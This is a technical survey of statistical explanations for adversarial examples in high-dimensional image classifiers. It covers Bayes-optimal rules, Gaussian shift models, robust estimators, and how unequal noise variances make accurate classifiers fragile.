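# Statistical accounts of adversarial examples in high-dimensional classifiers

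## What an adversarial example is, and what a statistical account of it consists of

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier's answer changes or becomes wrong. A classifier is a rule that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and moved its pixel values up or down by about one step of the 256 that an ordinary image file can store. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern of changes alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the attack did not work by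 adding a faint image of a gibbon to the photograph.

Statistical accounts of this effect start from an artificial data source instead of real photographs and networks. The source is simple enough that one can write down the best possible classifier and calculate its error and how far its decision boundary lies from typical inputs. If adversarial examples also occur in this setting, the calculation shows what causes them. Whether they have the same cause in real images and networks is a separate empirical question.

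### From pockets to linearity

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, trace the study of attacks on classifiers back at least to 2005. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, extended it to deep networks. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a wrong class they had chosen, and got AlexNet, then a leading image network, to classify pictures of quite different things as "ostrich". On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. The early guess was that adversarial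 examples sit in tiny pockets scattered through the space of inputs, and that they occur because deep networks are so nonlinear.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued nearly the opposite. They considered a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the d input values by a weight, adds up the products to get the score w·x, and answers according to the score's sign. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the score by w·η. If no single value may change by more than ε, the perturbation that raises the score most is η = ε·sign(w), which moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Reversing every change lowers the score most. With weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmd in either case, so the effect grows in proportion to d even though no value changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, and with weights of equal magnitude it shifts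 the score by only about εm√d. On MNIST, where d = 784, the aligned change is 28 times as effective as the random one, which fits the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues had found.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks by replacing w with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and taking a single step of size ε along its signs. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this fast gradient sign method raised the error of a linear 3-versus-7 classifier from 1.6% to 99% and made a deep "maxout" network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. They proposed that attacks transfer between models because different networks resemble the same underlying linear rule. The method gave this explanation some support, since the deep network and a shallow linear one chose the same wrong digit on 84.6% of the attacked images that both misclassified. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective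 on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted.

But this argument is incomplete, because a shift of εmd changes the classification only if it exceeds the classifier's original score w·x, which may also grow with d. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use the ratio |w·x| / ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. This ratio is the smallest change per coordinate that brings a linear classifier to its decision boundary. If every coordinate contributes a little evidence for the right class, the numerator and denominator both grow like d, and extra pixels don't help the attacker. If x has no systematic relation to w, the numerator grows only like √d, so the change needed shrinks as d grows. Determining which case holds requires a description of the data, not just the number of pixels.

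### Errors, budgets and norms

An input is a list x of d numbers, where d is the dimension. For an image, d is the number of pixel values. A classifier h divides the space of inputs into regions, one or more for each label, and its decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. The standard error is the share of unaltered inputs that h misclassifies. An attacker may add a perturbation δ whose size is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The robust error is the share of inputs that h misclassifies either unaltered or after some perturbation within that budget. It is never below the standard error, and the two are equal when ε = 0.

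Size needs a norm, and most of the literature uses one of two. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For every perturbation,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞,

and the right-hand side is an equality when all coordinates change by the same amount. That factor √d is large for images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.4. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. An attacker who spends it on every value produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels the same change per value has length 12.2.

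*VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust classifiers, uses this ℓ∞ budget and, on a separate track, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 alters each value by only about 2.3/255. Concentrated in one value, it can move that value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so each budget allows changes that the other forbids. A fixed ℓ2 length also allows less change per pixel as images get larger, so a theorem about "distance 1" has to be interpreted relative to d. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, divide the squared length by the number of coordinates, which makes images of different resolutions comparable.

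The gap between the two kinds of error is wide in practice. *VanillaBench* compares its CIFAR-10 entries with an ordinary classifier that is 99.44% accurate on unaltered images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used adversarial training, which is training on inputs perturbed to raise the classifier's loss. Their best network had a standard error of 6.32% and, at ℓ∞ budget 8/255, a robust error of at least 26.29%. The true robust error could be higher because it was measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack algorithms that can miss perturbations that exist. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed this network first on the public RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10.

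### The best possible classifier

For a known data distribution, the Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule with the lowest possible standard error. Suppose two classes, + and −, make up shares π₊ and π₋ of the data and have probability densities p₊ and p₋. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts + at a point x when class + is more probable there, which means π₊p₊(x) > π₋p₋(x), and predicts − otherwise. Equivalently, it predicts + when the likelihood ratio p₊(x)/p₋(x) exceeds π₋/π₊, a threshold that equals 1 when the classes are equally common.

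A one-dimensional example makes the rule concrete. Let the classes be equally common, with Gaussian distributions of standard deviation 1 around +1 and −1. They have the same shape and differ only by a shift, which makes them a location family. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

½(x + 1)² − ½(x − 1)² = 2x,

so the ratio passes 1 at x = 0 and the best rule is to answer with the sign of x. An input from class + falls below zero with probability Φ(−1) ≈ 15.9%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. By symmetry, 15.9% is the standard error. Now give an attacker a budget of 0.5. Every + input below 0.5 is lost, and so is every − input above −0.5, so the robust error is Φ(−0.5) ≈ 30.9%. The shares matter as well as the densities: if class + made up nine tenths of the data, the boundary would move to about −1.10.

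### Three meanings of a successful attack

Suppose an attacker moves x to a nearby point x′. Diochnos and colleagues sorted the literature's definitions of a successful attack by what the new answer h(x′) has to differ from. Here c(x) is the true label of x. In the Gaussian example the classes overlap, so no point has a certain label. In the table, the true label of a new point is the likelier class, and the original label of x is the class that produced it.

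| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Share of inputs in the Gaussian example, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) differs from h(x) | 24.2% |
| Error region | h(x′) differs from the true label of x′ | 0% |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) differs from the original label of x | 30.9% |

The three definitions give different figures for the same classifier and budget. The 24.2% are the inputs within 0.5 of the boundary. The corrupted-instance figure, which is the robust error defined above, also includes the 6.7% that lie further than 0.5 on the wrong side and are misclassified whatever the attacker does. The error-region figure is zero because the Bayes-optimal rule gives the likelier class everywhere, so there is no error region for the attacker to move an input into. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also notes that an optimal classifier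 can have zero adversarial risk under the error-region definition, while even the best classifier may not under the corrupted-instance definition.

All three agree if h classifies x correctly and the true label is the same everywhere within the budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider both conditions nearly met for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, which is why much experimental work can ignore the differences, though theoretical work cannot. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) identifies several more formulations, even for two classes and an ℓ2 attacker, and determines when they are equivalent.

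Conversely, a classifier can look robust under two definitions and fragile under the third. Diochnos and colleagues show this with strings of random bits. Suppose the true label is "yes" when 5 particular bits are all 1, and the learned rule outputs "yes" only when those 5 and 95 others are all 1. In a random string, about half of the 100 bits are 1, so changing the rule's output from "no" to "yes" takes about 50 flips. Making the rule wrong takes only two or three flips on average, because the attacker only has to set the 5 bits that determine the true label. The true label then becomes "yes" while the rule still outputs "no".

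This also happens with real images. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had succeeded against their best network. They counted 727 as no longer fitting their original label. For 39% of those 727, the network and most of the human viewers chose the same class, which was not the original label. The benchmark counts every such image as an error because it uses the original label, but by the error-region definition the network was arguably right about some of them. Excluding the 727 images raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three viewers from the research team are a weak basis for the exact count, but the effect is clearly not negligible at this budget.

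Petersen and Zech avoid the ambiguity with a stricter definition, under which h must classify x correctly and x′ incorrectly, and both points must belong to the same true class. Closely related attacks leave the true class probabilities unchanged, and these matter most where training data are limited.

### What an account has to specify

To calculate any of this, one has to specify a data distribution, a classifier, an attacker and a measure of "small". The linearity argument specifies the last three (a weight vector, an attacker who knows it, and the ℓ∞ norm) but no data distribution, so it doesn't determine the typical size of w·x. An account can cover the Bayes-optimal rule, every rule in some family, or the rule that a given training procedure produces from a finite sample, and its conclusions apply only to the classifiers it covers. Diochnos and colleagues point out that their three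 definitions concern only whether a suitable x′ exists. The definitions allow the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the true labels and the distribution, but finding x′ might still take an infeasible amount of computation.

Two easily confused claims differ in which classifiers they cover. The first is that no classifier can be robust on the given data. The Gaussian example supports a claim of this kind. If the attacker shifts every + input down by 0.5 and every − input up by 0.5, any classifier must tell apart two Gaussians centred on +0.5 and −0.5, and the best rule errs 30.9% of the time. Neither more data nor a different network can reduce the error below this rate.

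The other claim is only that the trained classifier is fragile. In a case adapted from Petersen and Zech, all inputs lie on a line segment that runs one unit either way from the origin in some direction u, and the class depends on which side of the origin the input is on. The rule sign(u·x) is always right, and its boundary is a full unit away from the ends of the segment. A rule with weights 0.1u + 0.9v, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to u, also labels every input correctly, so its standard error is zero and it too is Bayes-optimal. But its boundary runs almost along the segment, and even the end points are only 0.11 away from it. The attack moves an input off the segment, into a region where there are no data to test the rule on. A robust classifier exists here, but its standard error is the same as the fragile one's.

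The panda looks like the second situation. People still see a panda in the altered image, so some rule classifies it correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly noted that networks with enough hidden units can represent functions that resist attack, but ordinary training does not require them to learn one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues still consider it an open question whether the vulnerability of deep networks comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry and the data or from the networks' architecture. At the larger CIFAR-10 budget, human performance is a less certain guide. Assuming that people correctly label every image the network does, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label about 90% of the attacked test images correctly, compared with the network's 73.71%. But the attack targeted the network, and people could be less accurate on perturbations that target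 human vision.

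## Classes that differ by a shift: weak evidence added over many coordinates

Whether a linear classifier's score keeps pace with an attacker's effect on it depends on the data. The simplest useful model gives both classes the same noise and different centres. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + z,

where θ is a fixed list of d numbers and z is random noise, independent from one coordinate to the next, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Class + has its centre at θ and class − has its centre at −θ, so the two form a location family. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied this model with Gaussian noise. They regard its simplicity as a strength: if two Gaussian clouds already produce adversarial examples, nobody should be surprised to find them in neural networks.

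### The best rule and the distance to its boundary

For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

(‖x + θ‖² − ‖x − θ‖²) / 2σ² = 2θ·x / σ²,

which is positive exactly when θ·x is positive. The Bayes-optimal classifier is therefore sign(θ·x), a linear rule whose weights are the shifts themselves. It gives a coordinate with a tiny shift a tiny weight, but it does not ignore that coordinate.

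For an input from class +, the score θ·x has mean ‖θ‖² and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of θ. The score falls below zero with probability Φ(−‖θ‖/σ), which by symmetry is the standard error for both classes. The decision boundary θ·x = 0 is a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to θ, so each class centre lies at distance ‖θ‖ from it. The distances of individual inputs vary around that value with standard deviation σ.

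For a given noise level σ, ‖θ‖ determines both the error rate and the distance from the class centres to the boundary. A rule that errs 0.13% of the time has its boundary 3σ from the centres, whatever the number of coordinates d. Noise alone gives the inputs a length of about σ√d, so 3σ becomes a smaller fraction of their length as d grows.

### An example with 10,000 coordinates

Let d = 10,000 and σ = 1, and let every coordinate of θ equal 0.03. Then ‖θ‖ = 0.03 × √10,000 = 3. A single coordinate has the right sign Φ(0.03) = 51.2% of the time, but the sign of their sum is wrong only Φ(−3) = 0.13% of the time. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses the same arrangement as part of a larger model and shows that averaging d such coordinates gives over 99% accuracy when the shift in each is at least 3/√d, which is 0.03 here.

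Now an attacker lowers every coordinate of a + input by ε and raises every coordinate of a − input by ε. This shrinks the effective shift from 0.03 to 0.03 − ε, so the robust error is Φ(−100 × (0.03 − ε)).

| Change to every coordinate (ε) | ℓ2 norm of the perturbation | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 15.9% |
| 0.03 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 6 | 99.87% |

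At ε = 0.03, the attacker moves each coordinate by 3% of its noise level, and the rule does no better than guessing. The perturbation has length 3, compared with about 100 for the input. At ε = 0.06, the rule is almost always wrong. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) reports a matching result for a similar model, with accuracy over 99% on unaltered inputs and under 0.2% when the attacker can move each coordinate by twice the shift.

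The classifier also assigns high probability to its wrong answers. At the centre of class +, the log-likelihood ratio is 2‖θ‖² = 18, or odds of about 66 million to one in favour of class +. Moving every coordinate by 0.03 towards class − makes the odds even, and moving it by 0.06 makes them 66 million to one in favour of class −. The same perturbation works on nearly every input of a class because it depends only on θ. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason adversarial examples transfer between models. Classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source learn to use the same weak features, so an attack on those features affects all of them.

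The ratio |w·x| / ‖w‖₁ that Petersen and Zech use is 0.03 at the class centre for every d, so adding coordinates does not by itself reduce the change per coordinate that this attack needs. Dimension matters because a classifier with more coordinates can use a weaker signal in each one. With only 100 coordinates, a shift of 0.03 would give an error of 38%, and reducing the error to 0.13% would require a shift of 0.3. The smallest shift that permits a given accuracy falls as 1/√d, and the change needed for the attack falls with it. Schmidt and colleagues used a larger shift, about 1 per coordinate, so a classifier that uses the true θ withstands small changes. The vulnerability they found comes from having to learn θ from limited data.

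### Why random noise rarely finds the attack

Random changes mostly cancel in this linear score too. A random perturbation of length 3 moves the input only about 0.03 in the direction of θ. It would need a length of about 300, three times that of the input, to reach the boundary from a class centre.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turn this into a general bound. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an input, and a random perturbation comes uniformly from a ball of radius r, with r at least ε. The probability of crossing the boundary is then at most

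½ (1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2).

With d = 10,000 and random perturbations up to ten times as long as the smallest attack, this is less than 10⁻²².

They also compared gradient attacks with random perturbations on real images. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and in the median pair a gradient attack succeeded on 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. With perturbations up to five times as long as the smallest attack they had found, at least one of the 2,000 changed the network's answer for 2.6% of the images. At ten times the length, the figure was 41%. On ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 values each, the figure at ten times the length was 2.5% for one standard network and 1.4% for another.

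These results fit the model in direction but not in size. For a flat boundary and CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates, the bound implies that 2,000 random perturbations at ten times the attack length should succeed on at most about 0.02% of images. Either the networks' boundaries curve towards the images, or the boundaries are closer to the images than the attack found.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

The argument extends to other kinds of noise. Let f be the density of the noise in one coordinate. When the coordinates are independent, the log-likelihood ratio is a sum with one term for each coordinate, and the best rule compares this sum with a threshold. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the standard result on the best test between two known distributions, and then applies a central limit theorem to the sum. For a small shift, the term for coordinate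 i is

log f(xᵢ − θᵢ) − log f(xᵢ + θᵢ) ≈ 2θᵢ s(xᵢ), with s = −f′/f.

The score function s measures how fast the log-likelihood changes as the centre moves. For Gaussian noise, it is x/σ². The average of s² over the noise is the Fisher information I, which measures how much information one observation gives about the centre.

For an input from class +, the quantity θᵢ s(xᵢ) has mean and variance both about θᵢ²I. *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016) contains the corresponding step for the whole input: the Fisher information of independent coordinates adds up, which gives ‖θ‖²I when they all have the same noise. The sum is approximately Gaussian when d is large and no coordinate dominates, so

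standard error ≈ Φ(−‖θ‖√I).

Gaussian noise has I = 1/σ², which gives back the earlier formula.

If the noise is symmetric, the effect of the attack can be calculated exactly. Subtracting θᵢ from each coordinate i of a + input leaves only the noise z. Since z and −z are equally likely and give log-likelihood ratios of opposite sign, the best rule is wrong half the time. This holds for any symmetric noise, although the shape of the noise affects how small a shift the classifier can detect.

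Dong, Su and Zhang (2021) proved a related result about privacy in *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering*. A database can protect individuals by adding noise to its answers. An observer who wants to know whether one person's record is present must then distinguish the noise from a slightly shifted copy of it, which is the classifier's task in the shift model. For a broad class of noise in high dimension, including some noise with dependent coordinates, the observer's best trade-off between the two kinds of error approaches the trade-off for two Gaussians that differ by a shift. Fisher information determines the separation between the Gaussians. Numerical curves were already close to the limit in 30 dimensions.

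They also showed that Gaussian noise is the least informative for a given total variance. Laplace noise, whose density falls off as exp(−|z|/b), has twice the Fisher information of Gaussian noise with the same variance. In the 10,000-coordinate example, switching to Laplace noise would cut the standard error rate from 0.13% to about 0.001%.

Laplace noise also changes which attacks work. Its score function takes only the values 1/b and −1/b, so a coordinate's contribution to the sum rises linearly as the coordinate goes from −0.03 to 0.03 and stays constant outside that range. Under the Gaussian rule, changing a single coordinate by 300 cancels the sum for an average input. To do the same under the Laplace rule, an attacker would have to push about 200 coordinates from one end of the range to the other. Moving every coordinate by 0.03 still reduces the Laplace rule to guessing.

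The Laplace rule is easier to attack than the Gaussian rule when perturbations are measured by the ℓ2 norm. An average + input has about 400 coordinates between −0.03 and 0.03, the range in which the Laplace rule responds to small changes. Moving only these coordinates down to −0.03 brings the input to the boundary with a perturbation of length 0.7, compared with 3 for the Gaussian rule.

### The coordinates as repeated observations

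When every coordinate has the same shift μ, the d coordinates are d noisy observations of one number, either +μ or −μ. A classifier can estimate this number and use its sign to choose the class. The mean, the median and the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme observations, are all shift-equivariant estimators, meaning that if every observation moves by c, the estimate also moves by c. For well-behaved noise, their standard deviation is of order 1/√d. If the number is +0.03 and d is large enough to detect it, subtracting 0.03 from every observation moves the estimate from about 0.03 to about zero. These estimators cannot filter out this change as noise, because the classes also differ by a common shift.

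A Bayesian estimate behaves in the same way. Give the unknown location a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. With Gaussian noise, the posterior mean is the sample mean multiplied by

λ = dτ² / (dτ² + σ²).

In the running example, τ = 0.03 gives λ = 0.9, so changing every coordinate by 0.03 in the same direction moves the posterior mean by 0.027, nearly three times the posterior standard deviation of 0.0095. The prior shrinks the original estimate and the change by the same factor, so moving a typical estimate to zero takes the same attack strength as it would without the prior. As d grows, λ approaches 1 and the posterior mean behaves like the sample mean.

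Could a cleverer estimator resist? Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, show that in the worst case none improves on the sample mean. They let an adversary move all n observations of a location by the same amount, up to ε. The smallest mean squared error that any estimator can guarantee, across noise distributions with variance up to σ², is

ε² + σ²/n,

and the sample mean achieves it for every ε. With n = 10,000, σ = 1 and ε = 0.03, the two terms are 0.0009 and 0.0001. More observations reduce only the second. Chao and Dobriban also allow an adversary who coordinates different changes across the observations, and the worst perturbation again moves them all together, in the direction in which the sample mean already errs. Their theorem concerns an arbitrary unknown location, which is harder than choosing between two known values, but it rules out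 a general remedy.

If the noise has sharp edges, a classifier could use a far smaller shift, and an attacker would need only an equally small change. For noise uniform on an interval of width 1, the midpoint between the smallest and largest of n observations has a standard deviation of about 0.7/n. With 10,000 observations this is 0.00007, compared with 0.003 for the sample mean. The Fisher information formula does not cover this case, because the density jumps at the edges of the interval.

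Classical robust statistics addresses a different threat, in which a fraction of the observations may be wildly wrong. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (Lai and Bayraktar, 2018) compares this threat with an attacker who sees the whole dataset and may alter every observation, as long as the average size of the changes is at most η. The adversarial influence function is the largest change in the estimate that the attacker can cause, divided by η, as η goes to zero. For the location estimators studied, it is at least 1, and it equals 1 for the sample mean. For Huber's estimator, which limits the pull of observations far from the centre, it is √(1/β) under an ℓ2 limit, where β is the share of observations whose pull is not limited. For a trimmed mean that drops a tenth of the observations at each end, it is 1.12.

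The median is an extreme case of this trade-off. Its sign is the sign of the majority of coordinates, and each coordinate counts equally however large its value, which limits the effect of outliers. In the Gaussian example, about 5,120 coordinates have the correct sign and 4,880 the wrong one, so the classifier errs about 0.8% of the time. But about 120 of the coordinates with the correct sign are less than 0.03 away from zero. Pushing only these 120 just past zero produces a tie and takes a perturbation of length 0.19, compared with 3 for the sample mean. Lai and Bayraktar therefore designed estimators that minimize the adversarial influence function under a cap on the effect of outliers.

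Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, extended the analysis to observations with several coordinates. They compared their attacker to one who sees a picture and alters its pixels. However, their attacker alters a dataset that is then used to estimate a parameter, while an adversarial example is a single altered input to a trained classifier. The results apply to the shift model only because the shifts are equal, so the coordinates of one input can be treated as a dataset.

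### Sparse signals and shared noise

The result depends mainly on two assumptions, that the signal is spread over many coordinates and that the noise in them is independent. If only k of the 10,000 coordinates carry signal, with equal shifts, each shift must be 3/√k to give the same standard error of 0.13%.

| Coordinates with signal | Shift in each, and ℓ∞ budget that raises the error to 50% | Accuracy of one such coordinate |
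|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 99.87% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 61.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 51.2% |

The perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 3 in every row, or 3% of the input's length. But when a single coordinate holds all the signal, the attacker has to change it by three times its noise, which is a conspicuous change. A perturbation that is short compared with the whole input may therefore still be obvious in the few coordinates that carry the signal.

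Sutton and colleagues' main theoretical model illustrates this with two classes drawn from unit balls whose centres differ along one axis. The best rule uses only the coordinate along that axis. With 10,000 dimensions and centres 0.1 apart, it almost never errs, because a point in such a ball typically lies within about 0.01 of the centre along any given axis. The attack is small compared with the ball's radius but large compared with this variation along the axis.

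Shared noise does more damage to the argument. Suppose every pair of coordinates has a correlation of just 0.01, as when a slight change in lighting affects a whole photograph. The average of the coordinates then has variance

0.01 + 0.99/d,

and the first term does not shrink as d grows. With 10,000 coordinates and a shift of 0.03 in each, the standard error is now 38%. To restore it to 0.13% the shift has to be 0.3, ten times as large, and the attacker's change has to grow equally. Adding more coordinates barely helps the classifier, which can never achieve that error with a shift below 0.3. The 10,000 coordinates contain about as much evidence as 99 independent ones.

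This holds for a signal that moves all the coordinates the same way, as the shared noise does. If the shift is +0.03 in half of the coordinates and −0.03 in the other half, the best rule subtracts the sum of one half from the sum of the other. The shared noise cancels, and the error is slightly below the original 0.13%. So correlation protects broad, smooth differences between classes from small perturbations, but can leave fine patterns as vulnerable as before. The vulnerability depends on how much noise there is in the direction of the signal, so unequal variances matter too. Dong and colleagues' theorem correspondingly requires nearly equal Fisher information in all directions and excludes a small fraction of directions, including shifts confined to a few coordinates.

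Some evidence suggests that real data contain weak signals of the required kind. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with little correlation to the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained ordinary classifiers on increasing numbers of the weakly correlated pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. The shift model predicts these results, but they note that chance patterns in a limited training set can also cause a classifier to give weight to weakly correlated pixels. The experiment also covers only linear classifiers on simple images, the conditions most favourable to the theory.

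### When the attack turns one class into the other

The main objection to the shift model is that its attack can turn one class into the other. Subtracting 2θ from every + input turns class + exactly into class −, so no classifier or person could tell an altered input from an ordinary member of class − from the input alone. Subtracting only θ from + inputs and adding it to − inputs is enough to make the two classes identical. Under the error-region definition, the best rule makes no mistake here. The altered panda photograph seems different because people still label it correctly.

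Tsipras and colleagues' full model partly addresses this. It adds one coordinate that equals the label, +1 or −1, with a probability such as 95%, and a small perturbation cannot reverse its sign. An observer who relied only on that coordinate would still be 95% accurate under attack, much as a person still recognizes the panda. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that people may be naturally insensitive to some of the features that classifiers use.

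But the objection still holds if we define the true class as the one more probable under the model. The reliable coordinate gives odds of 19 to one for the original class. After a shift of twice θ, the weak coordinates of a typical input give odds of about 66 million to one against it. The altered input is therefore more likely to belong to the other class, and the classifier's answer is an error only by some other standard, such as the original label or human judgement. An attack that leaves the true class probabilities unchanged cannot change the answer of a rule that always picks the more likely class. It can succeed only against a classifier that does not match that rule, for example because it learned θ from too few inputs.

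## Unequal variances: when the most accurate classifier is fragile

The shift model gives every direction the same amount of noise, but photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. The brightness of a whole region varies a lot from one picture to the next, while the difference between two neighbouring pixels usually varies very little. A small difference between the classes in a low-noise direction can therefore be better evidence than a large difference in a noisy one. The most accurate classifier relies heavily on the low-noise direction, where an attacker needs only a small change to reverse the evidence.

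### Two Gaussians with a shared covariance

Let class + have mean μ and class − have mean −μ, both with Gaussian noise. The noise now has a covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair, and the two classes share it. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a short derivation of the best rule. The log-likelihood ratio is

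½(x + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + μ) − ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) = 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x,

so the Bayes-optimal classifier is sign(w·x) with weights w = Σ⁻¹μ. If the coordinates are independent, coordinate i has weight μᵢ/σᵢ², its class difference divided by its variance.

For an input from class +, the score w·x has mean μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Its variance is wᵀΣw, which is also μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The standard error and the distance from a class mean to the decision boundary are therefore

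standard error = Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)),

distance = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ / ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖.

When the noise is the same in every direction, these formulas reduce to those of the shift model, Φ(−‖μ‖/σ) and ‖μ‖. With unequal variances, accuracy can rise while the distance falls. If the noise in coordinate i shrinks towards zero while everything else stays fixed, the error goes to zero, but the distance goes to |μᵢ|, the class difference in that coordinate alone, however far apart the classes are in the others.

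### A strong feature and a faint one

An example with two features shows the effect. The strong feature has mean +1 in class + and −1 in class −, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The faint feature has means of ±0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Each of the faint feature's means is therefore 4 standard deviations from zero, compared with 2 for the strong feature. The most accurate rule gives the strong feature a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and the faint feature a weight of 0.02/0.000025 = 800.

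Kumano also derives the robust error of any linear rule with weights w against an ℓ2 budget ε, which is

Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw)).

| Features used | Standard error | Distance from class mean to boundary | Robust error at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, with optimal weights | 4 in a million | 0.025 | over 99.99% |
| Strong only | 2.3% | 1 | 2.9% |
| Faint only | 32 in a million | 0.02 | over 99.99% |

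Adding the faint feature to the strong one cuts the standard error by a factor of nearly 6,000 and the distance to the boundary by a factor of 40. A perturbation of 0.025 is about 2% of the length of a typical input, which is about 1.1, but it is five standard deviations of the faint feature, so it has a large effect on the classifier's output.

Suppose the attacker takes an input at the mean of class + and moves the faint feature from 0.02 to −0.02. The model then gives odds of about 26 billion to one in favour of class −, so the rule makes no mistake under the error-region definition. But the altered input resembles neither class. Its faint feature is 8 standard deviations from the mean of class +, and its strong feature is 4 standard deviations from the mean of class −. In the shift model, by contrast, an attack could produce an ordinary member of the other class.

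The faint feature can be a difference between two pixels rather than a single faint pixel. For example, two neighbouring pixels might each have a standard deviation of 0.354, with a correlation of 0.9998 between them. Their sum divided by √2 then has a standard deviation of 0.5, and their difference divided by √2 has a standard deviation of 0.005. If the class means are ±0.721 for one pixel and ±0.693 for the other, these two combinations are the strong and faint features above. Each pixel on its own separates the classes by a wide margin, but the best rule relies mainly on the difference between them.

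In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) connected fragility to low-variance directions early on. They compared a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid rule, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean, and measured fragility by the angle between the two rules' weight vectors. In the two-feature example, this angle is 88.6°. The nearest-centroid rule has an error rate of 2.3% in that example and its boundary is 1 unit from the class means, so it behaves like the rule that uses only the strong feature.

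Tanay and Griffin distinguished two reasons why a boundary might tilt. A low-variance direction may contain useful evidence, as here, in which case the gain in accuracy offsets the fragility. The boundary may also tilt without any benefit, because tilting along a low-variance direction barely changes the classifier's answers. For Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁶ in another, turning the weights from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the answer on only 0.2% of inputs. They attributed this second kind of tilt to overfitting. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) similarly compares linear predictors that correlate equally well with the true rule. When the variances fall off as a power law, a predictor whose errors lie in the low-variance directions is more vulnerable.

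### The data's own geometry and the attacker's norm

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the shared-covariance model in terms of a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's budget limits the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation δ. The classifier responds to the Mahalanobis length √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which measures δ in standard deviations of the data. In the two-feature example, a change of 0.025 has a Mahalanobis length of 5 along the faint feature and 0.05 along the strong one.

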